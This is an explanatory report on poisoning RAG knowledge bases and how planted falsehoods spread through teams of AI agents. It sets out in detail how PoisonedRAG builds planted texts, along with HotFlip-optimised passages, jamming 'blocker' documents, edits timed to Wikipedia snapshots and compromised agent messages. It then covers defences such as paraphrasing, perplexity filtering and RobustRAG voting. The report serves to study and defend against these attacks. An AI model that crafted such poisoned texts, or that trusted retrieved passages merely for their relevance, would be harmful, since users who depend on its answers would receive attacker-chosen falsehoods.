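# Knowledge-base poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation and its spread through teams of AI agents

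## How retrieval-augmented generation and agent teams work, and where false text can enter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions that dates from 2020. Software first finds documents relevant to a question, then passes them and the question to a language model, which writes the answer. Without retrieval, a model is limited to the information in its training data and often produces fluent but false statements on subjects about which it has no information. RAG addresses both weaknesses. It also lets a hospital or a company use a model with private files without retraining it.

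A RAG system retrieves texts from a store called its knowledge base, and the people who run the system have often written little of it. Anyone who can add a text to the knowledge base can therefore try to choose the system's answers. In knowledge poisoning, which some papers call "knowledge corruption", an attacker plants false texts in the knowledge base so that the system gives wrong answers, without changing the model's training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the attacker picks the target question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer "Tim Cook", who ran Apple when the paper appeared. The attack succeeds if a user who asks the question gets that name instead of Sam Altman's.

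Many systems now use several models for one task, with each model reading the others' output. In such a team, the wrong name can spread from the first model that picks it up to the others.

### From question to answer

Before it receives any questions, the system splits its documents into short passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers that represents a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. The system stores these embeddings in a database.

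When a user asks a question $Q$, an encoder turns the question into a vector too, and the retriever compares it with the vectors of the stored texts. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the score of a text $T$ is

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T))$$

where $f_Q$ encodes questions and $f_T$ encodes texts (in some systems they are the same network). $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors or their dot product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. The retriever returns the $k$ texts with the highest scores, the "top k". The software copies these into the prompt along with the question, and the model answers with them in view. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 5 by default, over knowledge bases that hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts.

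This procedure helps an attacker in two ways. The score measures similarity in meaning and ignores whether a text is true or its author reliable. The model also receives only the five highest-scoring texts, so a planted text needs only to outscore the fifth-best genuine one, even if the knowledge base holds millions. It then makes up a fifth of the texts the model reads before answering, and if planted texts take all five places, the model reads no genuine ones.

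A planted text can reach the top k and still fail to change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that the text has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the text is among those retrieved for the target question. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the target answer once the model reads it. A text can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a text that merely repeats "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" would score very high in retrieval but give the model no answer to repeat. A persuasive false report of Cook's move to OpenAI would meet the generation condition, but it has no effect if the retriever ranks it sixth and so leaves it out of the top k.

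### Who can plant a text, and what the attacker knows

An attacker's opportunity to plant false text depends on where the knowledge base comes from. If it comes from Wikipedia, any editor can write to it, and Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. If it comes from the open web, anyone can publish a page. Insiders can write to a private company store, and often outsiders can too. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, give the examples of customer feedback and network logs, which both contain text from people the company has no reason to trust. A customer who files a support ticket may be writing into the knowledge base without knowing it. Such outsiders can usually add and revise their own text but cannot delete anyone else's, so the genuine documents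 stay in place and compete with the planted one.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has access to the retriever's parameters and black-box if not, but black-box attackers differ in what else they can access. In the black-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever, query the language model, or read the knowledge base. The black-box attacker of Shafran and colleagues can put questions to the finished system and see its answers. Their main method depends on this access, so it would not work in the setting of Zou and colleagues. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, the method tries 32 altered versions of a document and keeps whichever moves the system's answer closest to the desired one.

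Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, also allow their black-box attacker to send queries. A success rate for a "black-box attack" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker could do so. They also separate access to the model from knowledge of the data, so an outsider who has seen part of the knowledge base is a different opponent from an insider who can inspect the retriever's weights but has never seen the documents. Their white-box attacker may have the language model's parameters as well as the retriever's, whereas that of Zou and colleagues has only the retriever's. Access to the retriever's parameters is a modest assumption, since many operators use a retriever that anyone can download. ChatRTX, NVIDIA's RAG product, uses one by default.

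### Poisoned training data and planted instructions

Knowledge poisoning resembles two other attacks, and the OpenAI question helps show how they differ. One is training-data poisoning. Suppose an attacker publishes false pages about Tim Cook early enough for a developer to collect them as training data. A model trained on those pages may name Cook even when it is given no document, and fixing it may involve retraining. Knowledge poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so the operator can undo the damage by deleting the false passage, if somebody finds it. Zou and colleagues add that an attacker will struggle to corrupt the training of a model from Google or Meta, but can reach the knowledge base of a system that uses one.

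In indirect prompt injection, the other related attack, the attacker plants an instruction rather than a false fact in text that the model will read. Language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text and do not reliably distinguish between them. Job applicants have exploited this by hiding instructions in white text in their résumés so that a screening model would rate them highly. In the OpenAI case, the planted document would contain an instruction to answer "Tim Cook", but no claim that Cook had changed jobs.

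Researchers disagree about whether RAG poisoning is a kind of prompt injection. Shafran and colleagues class all of it as indirect prompt injection, with the added difficulty that the planted text must first be retrieved. Zou and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate attack and compare their own against it. The narrower usage seems more useful for thinking about defence, because a filter that looks for commands can catch a planted instruction but not a passage that merely states a falsehood in the tone of a news report. Shafran and colleagues themselves argue that defences against prompt injection have less effect on their documents that contain no instructions.

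### A wrong answer or no answer

An attacker may also want to stop the system from answering, which Shafran and colleagues call jamming. One added document, which they call a blocker, causes the system to reply that it lacks the information or that an answer would be unsafe, even though the genuine documents containing the answer are still in the prompt. A business owner might use this to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary. The attack is easy to overlook because refusals are common in ordinary use and contain no claim to check. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on existing safety measures tended to be more vulnerable, which makes sense if the attack exploits a trained tendency to refuse.

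*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists jamming under denial of service, separately from attacks that plant a wrong answer. The techniques overlap, since an attacker can use a method for planting a wrong answer with a refusal as the target. From here on, this report focuses on wrong answers chosen by the attacker, which a user may believe and another system may reuse.

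Such attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack reaches its goal. Zou and colleagues treat each target question as a case and count a success if the target answer occurs anywhere in the system's reply. This rule is lenient, since a reply that named Tim Cook only to deny that he runs OpenAI would count as a success. They therefore also judged replies by hand for five models, and these counts were mostly a little lower, with a largest gap of eight percentage points. The two methods agree closely enough to trust large differences between attacks, but not small ones.

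### Teams of agents

An agent, in this literature, is a language model with a role, a memory and often some tools, such as a web search. An agent team (the papers say "multi-agent system") is a set of agents that exchange messages while working on one task. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe it as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ means that $i$ receives what $j$ writes. Agent $i$ then produces the response

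$$R_i = \mathrm{LLM}\big(Q \cup \{R_j : j \text{ sends to } i\}\big)$$

so that it answers from the question and from its neighbours' last messages. Work proceeds in rounds. In the next round each agent answers again, with the messages of the previous round as its new material. In many set-ups an agent also sees its own earlier answers.

The pattern of arrows is the team's topology. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, compared five topologies, each with five agents:

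| Topology | Who reads whom | Who gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Every agent reads the four others | Majority vote |
| Mesh | Every agent reads three others | Majority vote |
| Star | Four outer agents read the centre, and the centre then reads them | The centre |
| Chain | Each agent reads only the one before it | The last agent |
| Cycle | As in the chain, after which the first agent reads the last | The first agent |

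Miao and colleagues also test trees, in which messages branch out from a root, and random graphs.

How quickly a false claim spreads depends on both the arrows between agents and the order in which the agents speak. In the fully connected and mesh teams, all agents answer at once, so a claim can cross only one arrow per round. In *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent speaks only after every agent that sends to it has spoken. A false claim can then travel from the first agent to the last in a chain of five within a single round. If all five spoke at once, it would reach the last agent four rounds after the first agent stated it. Three rounds can therefore mean different amounts of exposure in different papers.

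Chataigner and colleagues measured how an agent's position affects its influence on the others. They asked agents to make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and replaced chosen agents' messages with a verdict openly based on the person's sex. When the agents ran on Qwen3-8B and were arranged in a star, replacing the central agent's message changed about 27 per cent of the outer agents' decisions. Replacing the messages of one, two or three outer agents hardly changed the centre's final decision. These figures may not carry over to knowledge poisoning, because the replaced messages were crude prejudiced verdicts rather than false documents, and all five agents ran on the same small model. But a claim from the centre of any star can reach every other agent, because the centre is connected to all of them.

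When agents vote, a team's attack success rate (ASR) can differ from how often the attack changes the team's answer. Wang and colleagues define a team's ASR as the proportion of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. If three of eight agents give the false answer, Tim Cook, the ASR is 37.5 per cent, but a vote among the eight could still return the correct answer, Sam Altman. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced the messages of four agents in the second round of a mesh, Qwen3-8B agents changed 10 per cent of their later decisions, but the team changed only 5 per cent of its final ones. Because the definition of Wang and colleagues counts incorrect as well as malicious behaviour, it also seems to include mistakes that agents would have made without an attack. An ASR of 40 per cent for a team and one of 40 per cent for a single RAG system therefore measure different things and are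 not directly comparable.

### Four ways into a team

False text can enter a team through the documents that one agent retrieves. Suppose an agent searches the web, finds the planted report about Tim Cook, and passes the name on to the others. To get this far, the planted text had to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The agent that passed it on is a misinformed agent, meaning one that is honest but wrong about the facts. The other agents see only its message, not the report, so they cannot judge the source unless the message carries its provenance (the record of which source a claim came from and which agents passed it on).

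A knowledge base that several agents share is a second way for false text to enter, and probably a worse one for a team that votes. Every agent that looks up the question may retrieve the same planted passage. Their answers then agree because they share a source, but the vote counts them as independent confirmation.

An agent's memory, its stored record of earlier exchanges, is a third place where false text can enter, and a false entry there can outlast the conversation that produced it. Miao and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, use "memory poisoning" both for forged records of past conversations and for false texts in an external knowledge base, so a "memory attack" in their results may target a knowledge base rather than an agent's memory.

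Lastly, false text can enter as a message. Some experimenters create a compromised agent by writing its prompt so that it argues for a wrong answer. Chataigner and colleagues overwrite the message itself, which gives them exact control over what the neighbours read. In both cases the message bypasses the retriever, so it reaches every agent at the end of an arrow without having to outrank other text, and it only has to meet the generation condition. An experiment that starts from a planted message can therefore show how far a falsehood spreads within a team, but not how often a planted document would introduce one.

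## From meaningless planted passages to PoisonedRAG, 2022 to 2024

Researchers worked on the retrieval condition and the generation condition separately before anyone designed a text to meet both. By the end of 2023, one group could make a passage that a retriever returned for most questions, but it was gibberish and gave a model no answer to repeat. Two other groups had used language models to write convincing falsehoods, but mostly left retrieval to chance. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues first posted in February 2024 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, combined the two approaches.

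### Gibberish in the top 20

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted a handful of passages that a retriever would rank among its top 20 for a wide range of questions, including questions the attacker had never seen. Given $n$ sample questions, they looked for the passage $a$ with the highest average score:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_Q(Q_i)\cdot f_T(a')$$

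A passage consists of tokens (words or fragments of words), so an attacker has to change it by swapping whole tokens rather than adjusting it gradually. Zhong and colleagues did this with a technique based on HotFlip, a 2018 method for finding small changes that mislead a text classifier. Their program starts from a random genuine passage and picks one position in it. It computes the gradient, which describes how the score responds to small changes in the vector of the token at that position. Multiplying the gradient by another token's vector gives a quick estimate of how much that token would raise the score. The program computes the real score for the 100 most promising tokens, keeps the best one, and moves on to another position. After 5,000 such steps, it has a 50-token string that is unreadable apart from a few words, such as "bulls" and "baskets" in a string made for basketball questions.

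Zhong and colleagues grouped similar sample questions and made one passage for each group to cover more questions. The attack is white-box because computing the gradient requires the retriever's parameters. It also needs many sample questions, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete training set of questions.

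The results varied greatly between retrievers. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions with answers in Wikipedia, the knowledge base held 2.7 million passages. With Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84 per cent of test questions, and ten passages raised the figure to 98 per cent. With DPR, which was trained on labelled pairs, one planted passage reached the top 20 for none of the questions, and 50 passages raised the figure to only 19 per cent. With 500 passages, the figure was at least 50 per cent for every retriever in that comparison. Passages made for Contriever with Natural Questions also worked on other subjects, reaching the top 20 for 94 per cent of questions about finance.

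The planted passages did not work on other retrievers. Even when transferred between Contriever and a version of it with further training, they affected fewer than 0.5 per cent of questions. Their success rate was zero against BM25, an older method that scores texts by the words they share with the question.

Zhong and colleagues traced much of the attack's power to the dot product's dependence on vector length. The planted passages had very long vectors, which made up for the fact that no single passage can point in the direction of thousands of different questions. When they capped the length of all passage vectors, the success rate of 50 planted passages against Contriever fell from 99.4 to 0.6 per cent, while the share of ordinary questions with a correct passage in the top 20 fell only from 56.7 to 53.4 per cent. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, could also separate the planted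 passages from genuine ones almost perfectly by how improbable their word sequences were.

In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave the passages a message by fixing a conspiracy slogan at the start of each and letting the program alter only the tokens after it. Planting one such passage put the slogan in the top 20 results for 12 per cent of questions, and planting ten did so for 60 per cent. A person scrolling through search results would soon see the slogan, but a RAG system would be unlikely to repeat it because it answers none of the questions. PoisonedRAG later used the same construction, a readable message joined to a string that gets it retrieved, but chose the message to fit the question.

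### Falsehoods written by language models

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) attacked fact-checking systems, which retrieve sentences about a claim and decide whether they support it, refute it or leave it open. For each claim, they had GROVER, a language model trained on news, write ten articles with the claim as the headline. They added the articles to the evidence for FEVER, a benchmark of claims checked against Wikipedia, and tested the systems on claims that the genuine evidence refuted or left open.

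Accuracy fell from 73 to 29 per cent for the system CorefBERT, from 71 to 29 per cent for KGAT, and from 76 to 52 per cent for MLA. When Du and colleagues let only one poisoned sentence reach CorefBERT, its accuracy still fell to 35 per cent. The attack worked best on claims that the genuine evidence neither supported nor refuted, presumably because nothing retrieved contradicted the false article. CorefBERT's accuracy on those claims fell from 72 to 18 per cent, compared with a fall from 74 to 40 per cent on claims that the genuine evidence refuted.

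Du and colleagues also tried adding 74 million documents from a collection of real online media, many times the million or so that GROVER had written, and CorefBERT lost less than three points. The machine-written articles probably did more harm because GROVER wrote each one for a particular claim, so its sentences resembled the claim closely enough to be picked as evidence. If so, the articles already partly met the retrieval condition, though nobody had planned it. The setup also helped, because the first retrieval step matched claims to documents by the Wikipedia pages associated with each, which made an article headlined with the claim easier to retrieve.

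Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, applied the attack to question answering. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write one false document per question and planted these documents in a knowledge base of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In one version, GPT-3.5 wrote an article supporting a false answer. In another, it altered a genuine article as little as possible. In a third, it restated the false answer in ten different ways, without trying to produce an article a person would believe.

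The crude restatements did the most harm. When DPR retrieved the passages and FiD, a model that reads many passages at once, answered from them, the supporting articles cut the share of exactly correct answers from 50 to 42 per cent, and the restatements cut it to 31 per cent. When BM25 retrieved the passages for FiD instead, the restatements cut the share from 41 to 15 per cent. BM25 ranks passages higher when they share words with the question, and restating an answer ten times repeats most of the question's words, which would explain the larger drop. Accuracy fell even though FiD read 100 passages for each question, of which typically only one or two can have come from the false document. These figures count lost correct answers, a looser measure of the attack's success than how often the system gave the attacker's chosen answer.

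Zou and colleagues call PoisonedRAG the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. The claim is fair if it means that PoisonedRAG was the first to deliberately design text to meet both conditions. But Pan and colleagues had already planted false documents in a system that retrieved passages and gave them to GPT-3.5, which is how RAG works. Their restatements were also close to the text Zou and colleagues would later use.

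### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

An attacker still has to get the text into the knowledge base. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Developers who want all of Wikipedia usually download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopaedia taken at a certain time. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the false version into the snapshot, even if an editor restores the page minutes later. The paper is about training data, but the technique applies equally to a knowledge base. A RAG system built on that snapshot would keep the false text until its operator loaded a newer one, and a reader who checked the live page would find nothing wrong.

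The 6.5 per cent estimate measures access to Wikipedia's pages, not whether a retriever would rank the edited passages highly or a model would base its answers on them. But an attacker with a few target questions would need only a tiny fraction of those pages, since Zou and colleagues planted five short texts per question.

### How PoisonedRAG builds a planted text

Zou and colleagues begin by writing the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. The attacker has $M$ target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ with target answers $R_1,\dots,R_M$, and may plant $N$ texts for each question. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the genuine knowledge base, $\Gamma$ the set of all planted texts, and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ the $k$ texts that the retriever returns for $Q_i$ from the two combined. The attacker wants the $\Gamma$ that solves

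$$\max_{\Gamma}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The quantity to maximise is the attack success rate (ASR).

The attacker cannot solve this directly, because he can neither read $\mathcal{D}$ nor query the model that answers. Zou and colleagues therefore split the problem into two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the planted text belongs to $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$, since otherwise it has no influence. For the generation condition, they use a test that the attacker can run without access to the target system: a language model should answer $R_i$ when the planted text is the only document in the prompt. They reason that a text that succeeds alone is more likely to succeed alongside other documents.

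PoisonedRAG describes both conditions as necessary. The retrieval condition plainly is, but the generation condition, tested on each text alone, is closer to a rule of thumb. A text that fails the test might still change the answer when it is retrieved with four others that make the same claim. Passing the test doesn't guarantee success either, because genuine documents may be retrieved too. With one planted text and four genuine ones, the attack failed in about half of cases.

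The two conditions can pull against each other, since every sentence about Tim Cook's career makes a text a little less similar to the target question. Zou and colleagues resolve this by building each planted text $P$ from two parts placed end to end:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

The part $I$ carries the false information and $S$ makes the retriever rank the whole text highly.

The attacker makes $I$ first. A language model, GPT-4 in most of the experiments, receives the question and the target answer and writes a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to conclude that the answer is correct. The attacker then runs the home test with $I$ as the only document. If the test gives a different answer, the writer model tries again, for up to 50 attempts. On average, this took 1.2 to 2.7 queries per text, depending on the benchmark. The writer model need not be strong. With Llama-2-7B, a small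 open model, given two worked examples, the black-box ASR was still 92 per cent on Natural Questions and 96 per cent on HotpotQA, though it fell to 79 per cent on MS MARCO.

In the black-box setting, $S$ is the target question. The attacker does not know which retriever the system uses, but almost any retriever will place a text that opens with the question close to that question. Repeating the question also adds no facts that would weaken $I$. Once the attacker has $I$, adding $S$ takes about a microsecond.

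In the white-box setting, the attacker can compute embeddings and gradients, and so can search for an opening that scores higher than the question:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'}\; \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

The search starts from the question and uses HotFlip to swap tokens, while $I$ stays fixed. It takes about 26 seconds per text and produces a jumbled opening that keeps some of the question's words. Zou and colleagues also tried TextFooler, which replaces words only with synonyms. TextFooler took two to three times as long but kept the opening readable. Its ASR on the three benchmarks was 93, 98 and 84 per cent, compared with 97, 94 and 90 per cent for HotFlip.

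### The test and its main results

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three benchmarks. The knowledge bases for Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain 2.7 and 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia, and the one for MS MARCO contains 8.8 million texts from web pages. They chose 100 target questions from each benchmark and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question ($N=5$), and the retriever, Contriever by default, returned five ($k=5$). Google's PaLM 2 was the default model for answering.

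| Benchmark | Correct answers without attack | Black-box ASR | White-box ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 83% | 91% | 90% |

The system's ordinary errors cannot explain these rates. Without any attack, PaLM 2 got 30 of the 100 questions from Natural Questions wrong, but a wrong answer counts towards the ASR only if it contains the target answer GPT-4 generated, which would seldom happen by chance. The attack worked about as well on the seven other models that Zou and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Across all eight models and three benchmarks, the black-box ASR ranged from 88 to 99 per cent. GPT-4, the most capable model, gave the target answer to 97, 93 and 92 per cent of the questions on the three benchmarks.

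White-box access gave attackers almost no advantage, so keeping the retriever secret would protect a system very little. With 100 questions, an observed rate of 97 per cent could reflect a true rate of about 91 to 99 per cent, so most of the differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. The optimised openings did raise the share of planted texts among those retrieved, from 96 to 100 per cent on Natural Questions and from 89 to 94 per cent on MS MARCO. Zou and colleagues suspect that the jumbled openings also made the texts slightly less persuasive, which would cancel the gain. They also suggest that an opening question helps the model to take what follows as the answer.

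The design favoured the attacker in some respects. All the target questions were closed, with short factual answers, so a planted text needed to support only a single name, date or number. Zou and colleagues promise to discuss open-ended questions, but their discussion section covers fact-checking instead, where the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the black-box setting. The answering model was instructed to use the retrieved texts and to say it did not know if the answer was not there, with no hint that a text might be false. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and later work tests whether newer models reading longer documents behave the same way.

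### What each half of the text contributes

The clearest evidence for the two conditions is a comparison with attacks that meet only one of them. Zou and colleagues planted five texts of each kind for every question and recorded both the ASR and an F1 score. F1 combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that the retriever returns. Here both shares are out of five and therefore equal, so multiplying F1 by five gives the average number of planted texts in the prompt. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, the results were:

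| Planted text | F1 | Planted texts among the five retrieved, on average | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3% |
| Gibberish made by the method of Zhong and colleagues | 0.99 | about 5 | 1% |
| A string optimised to make a language model give the answer | 0.0 | 0 | 2% |
| An instruction to give the target answer | 0.73 | about 3.7 | 62% |
| The false information $I$ alone | 0.48 | 2.4 | 69% |
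| Full attack, black-box | 0.96 | 4.8 | 97% |
| Full attack, white-box | 1.0 | 5.0 | 97% |

Copies of the bare question filled all five places and left PaLM 2 with no information. It gave the target answer 3 per cent of the time, roughly how often that wrong answer turns up by coincidence. The gibberish did no better, for the same reason. For the third row, Zou and colleagues adapted a method for breaking models' safety training to produce strings that push a model towards the target answer, but the retriever never returned one.

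One test used the false information alone, which is the same persuasive text as in the full attack without the question in front. The retriever returned 2.4 of the five planted texts on average, and PaLM 2 gave the target answer to 69 per cent of the questions. Adding the question doubled the number retrieved to 4.8 and raised the ASR to 97 per cent. The question can help by displacing genuine texts and by making each planted text more convincing, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. But the displacement is large. In the full attack, all five texts the model receives are usually planted, and on about one question in five (if the missing texts are spread out) one of them is genuine. The ASR of 97 per cent therefore mostly measures how a model behaves when almost nothing in its input contradicts the falsehood.

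On HotpotQA, the false information alone already had an F1 of 0.99 and an attack success rate of 100 per cent, so putting the question in front achieved nothing. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several documents and tend to name specific people and works, and a passage written to answer them would naturally repeat those names. The results on MS MARCO were closer to those on Natural Questions, with an attack success rate of 57 per cent for the false information alone and 91 per cent for the full attack. The opening question thus matters less when a natural answer already shares many words with the question.

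The comparison is also slightly unfair to earlier work. Zou and colleagues used only the false information, $I$, to represent the disinformation attacks of Du and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues. But the strongest attack of Pan and colleagues restated the answer ten times in wording close to the question, so a retriever would probably have returned such a text more often than $I$.

The retriever returned the planted instruction more often than the false information alone, yet the instruction had a lower ASR. This suggests that PaLM 2 was more likely to accept a false statement than to obey a command in a document, although averages over questions cannot prove it. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly all the texts of both kinds, the ASR was 93 per cent for the instruction and 100 per cent for the false information.

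### How many planted texts it takes

To isolate the generation condition, Zou and colleagues also bypassed the retriever and fixed the number of planted texts among the five in the prompt. The black-box texts gave these success rates:

| Planted texts out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
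| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one planted text appeared beside four genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer about half the time. If PaLM 2 had followed the majority of texts, one or two planted texts would almost always have failed. Its answers seem instead to have followed whichever text answered the question most directly, and few texts do that better than one that opens with the question and then answers it. For some questions, the four genuine texts may also have lacked the correct answer, since the system got 30 per cent of the Natural Questions wrong even without an attack.

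When only one text was present, the white-box texts did worse than the black-box ones, scoring 40, 51 and 35 per cent. The test did not involve retrieval, so the gap supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that a text is more convincing when it starts with a readable question.

The same pattern appeared when the attacker planted fewer texts or the system retrieved more. With $k$ at 5, the ASR rose as $N$ went from 1 to 5 and then leveled off, because the system retrieved only five texts. With $N$ at 5, the ASR stayed high up to $k=5$ and declined beyond it, as genuine texts filled the added places. Most other settings had little effect. The length of $I$ made little difference over the range Zou and colleagues tested, and putting the question at the end of the planted text instead of the beginning changed the black-box ASR by at most three percentage points.

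The choice of similarity measure affects PoisonedRAG and the gibberish attack differently. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages failed completely when the retriever ignored vector length and scored by the cosine of the angle alone. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts reached ASRs of 99, 100 and 93 per cent under the cosine, slightly better than under the dot product, because they are close to the question in meaning and don't need long vectors. The same property lets them work across retrievers. On Natural Questions, the black-box ASR was 97 per cent with Contriever, 96 with its further-trained version and 95 with ANCE.

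### Larger and more elaborate systems

Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a chatbot with a knowledge base of 21 million passages from a December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. The black-box ASR was 95, 100 and 94 per cent for the three sets of questions, so a knowledge base several times larger offered no protection. They did not edit Wikipedia itself. If an attacker did, the chatbot's software would cut the edited article into 100-word passages, which might separate the planted question from the false answer or mix both with genuine text.

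Two more elaborate forms of RAG resisted the attack somewhat better. Self-RAG uses a model trained to decide when to retrieve and to criticise its own drafts, and CRAG adds a component that grades the retrieved texts. The black-box ASR on Natural Questions was 77 per cent against Self-RAG and 78 per cent against CRAG. Both systems are still vulnerable, as Zou and colleagues conclude, because they check mainly for relevance and a planted text is highly relevant. The drop of about 20 points was nevertheless larger than the drop from rewording questions, which they tested as a defence. Both the checking and the different models involved may have contributed to it.

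The attack was weakest against an agent that could search the knowledge base several times before answering, with success rates of 72, 58 and 52 per cent. Such an agent writes its own search queries, so a planted text that opens with the user's exact question may lose some of its advantage.

An operator would be unlikely to notice the planted texts in ordinary use or by monitoring the system's general accuracy. Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, 0.3 per cent retrieved a black-box text, and none received a different answer because of it. With white-box texts, 0.9 per cent retrieved one and 0.4 per cent received a different answer.

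Some of the attack's failures came from the model that wrote the planted texts. When asked to support a false answer, GPT-4 occasionally set it in an imaginary world or mentioned the truth in passing. One text about the name of a chemical ion gave the target answer but also included the usual name, acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". Another text set its false claim about the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification and then named the real composer, but the automatic count still scored this as a success. An attacker could remove such slips by reading the texts before planting them.

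### The defences that Zou and colleagues tried

Rewording the user's question before retrieval is a possible defence against the black-box attack, which depends on guessing that question. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question and sent those to the retriever instead. The ASR fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 on MS MARCO. The paraphrases kept the meaning of the question, so the planted texts remained close to them, and on HotpotQA the retriever still returned nearly all of the planted texts. The attack can therefore still work when users do not type the exact words the attacker expected.

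A second defence tries to detect unnatural text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Zhong and colleagues had detected their own gibberish passages this way. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most of PoisonedRAG's texts would also reject a large share of genuine ones. This is unsurprising for the black-box texts, because each combines an ordinary question with a fluent passage written by GPT-4.

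The finding is less convincing for the white-box texts, which open with a jumble of words. Zou and colleagues report that these were only slightly easier to detect, but they name cl100k_base as the model that supplied the perplexities, and it only splits text into tokens and does not predict words. It is therefore unclear what their scores measured, and a test with an actual language model might detect the white-box texts much better. The black-box attack works equally well without the jumble, so an attacker would lose little by using it instead.

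Removing duplicate texts did not change the attack success rate. The filter deleted only exact copies, and GPT-4 had written a different passage each time. The five black-box texts for a question all contain that question word for word, so a looser comparison might have caught them, but Zou and colleagues did not try one.

Retrieving more texts helped most on HotpotQA, the only benchmark for which Zou and colleagues state a figure. With five planted texts, raising $k$ from 5 to 50 cut the black-box ASR from 99 to 41 per cent, which is still high given that planted texts made up only about a tenth of what the model read. Answering each question also takes more computation, since the model has to read ten times as many texts. An attacker can also plant more texts, and when Zou and colleagues did so with $k$ still at 50, the ASR rose again. Later defences therefore try to limit the influence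 of any one text or to remove suspect texts before the model answers.

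## The first defences: voting, filtering, detection and tracing, 2024 to 2025

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RobustRAG, a defence that limits the damage from a planted text. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved text, so a planted text can corrupt only the answer written from it. Software then combines the answers.

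### Voting on separate answers

For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough to combine the answers. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents for the OpenAI question. Six lead the model to answer "Sam Altman", one leads it to answer "Tim Cook", and three contain nothing useful, so the model abstains. Altman leads by five votes. An attacker who replaces one of Altman's six documents with a false one takes a vote from Altman and gives it to Cook, which cuts the lead by two. After two replacements Altman still wins by four votes to three, but after three replacements Cook wins by four to three. In general, if the right answer has $a$ votes and its closest rival has $b$, the right answer is certain to survive $r$ replacements when

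$$a - r > b + r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

In the example $(6-1)/2$ is 2.5, so the vote withstands two replacements and may not withstand three.

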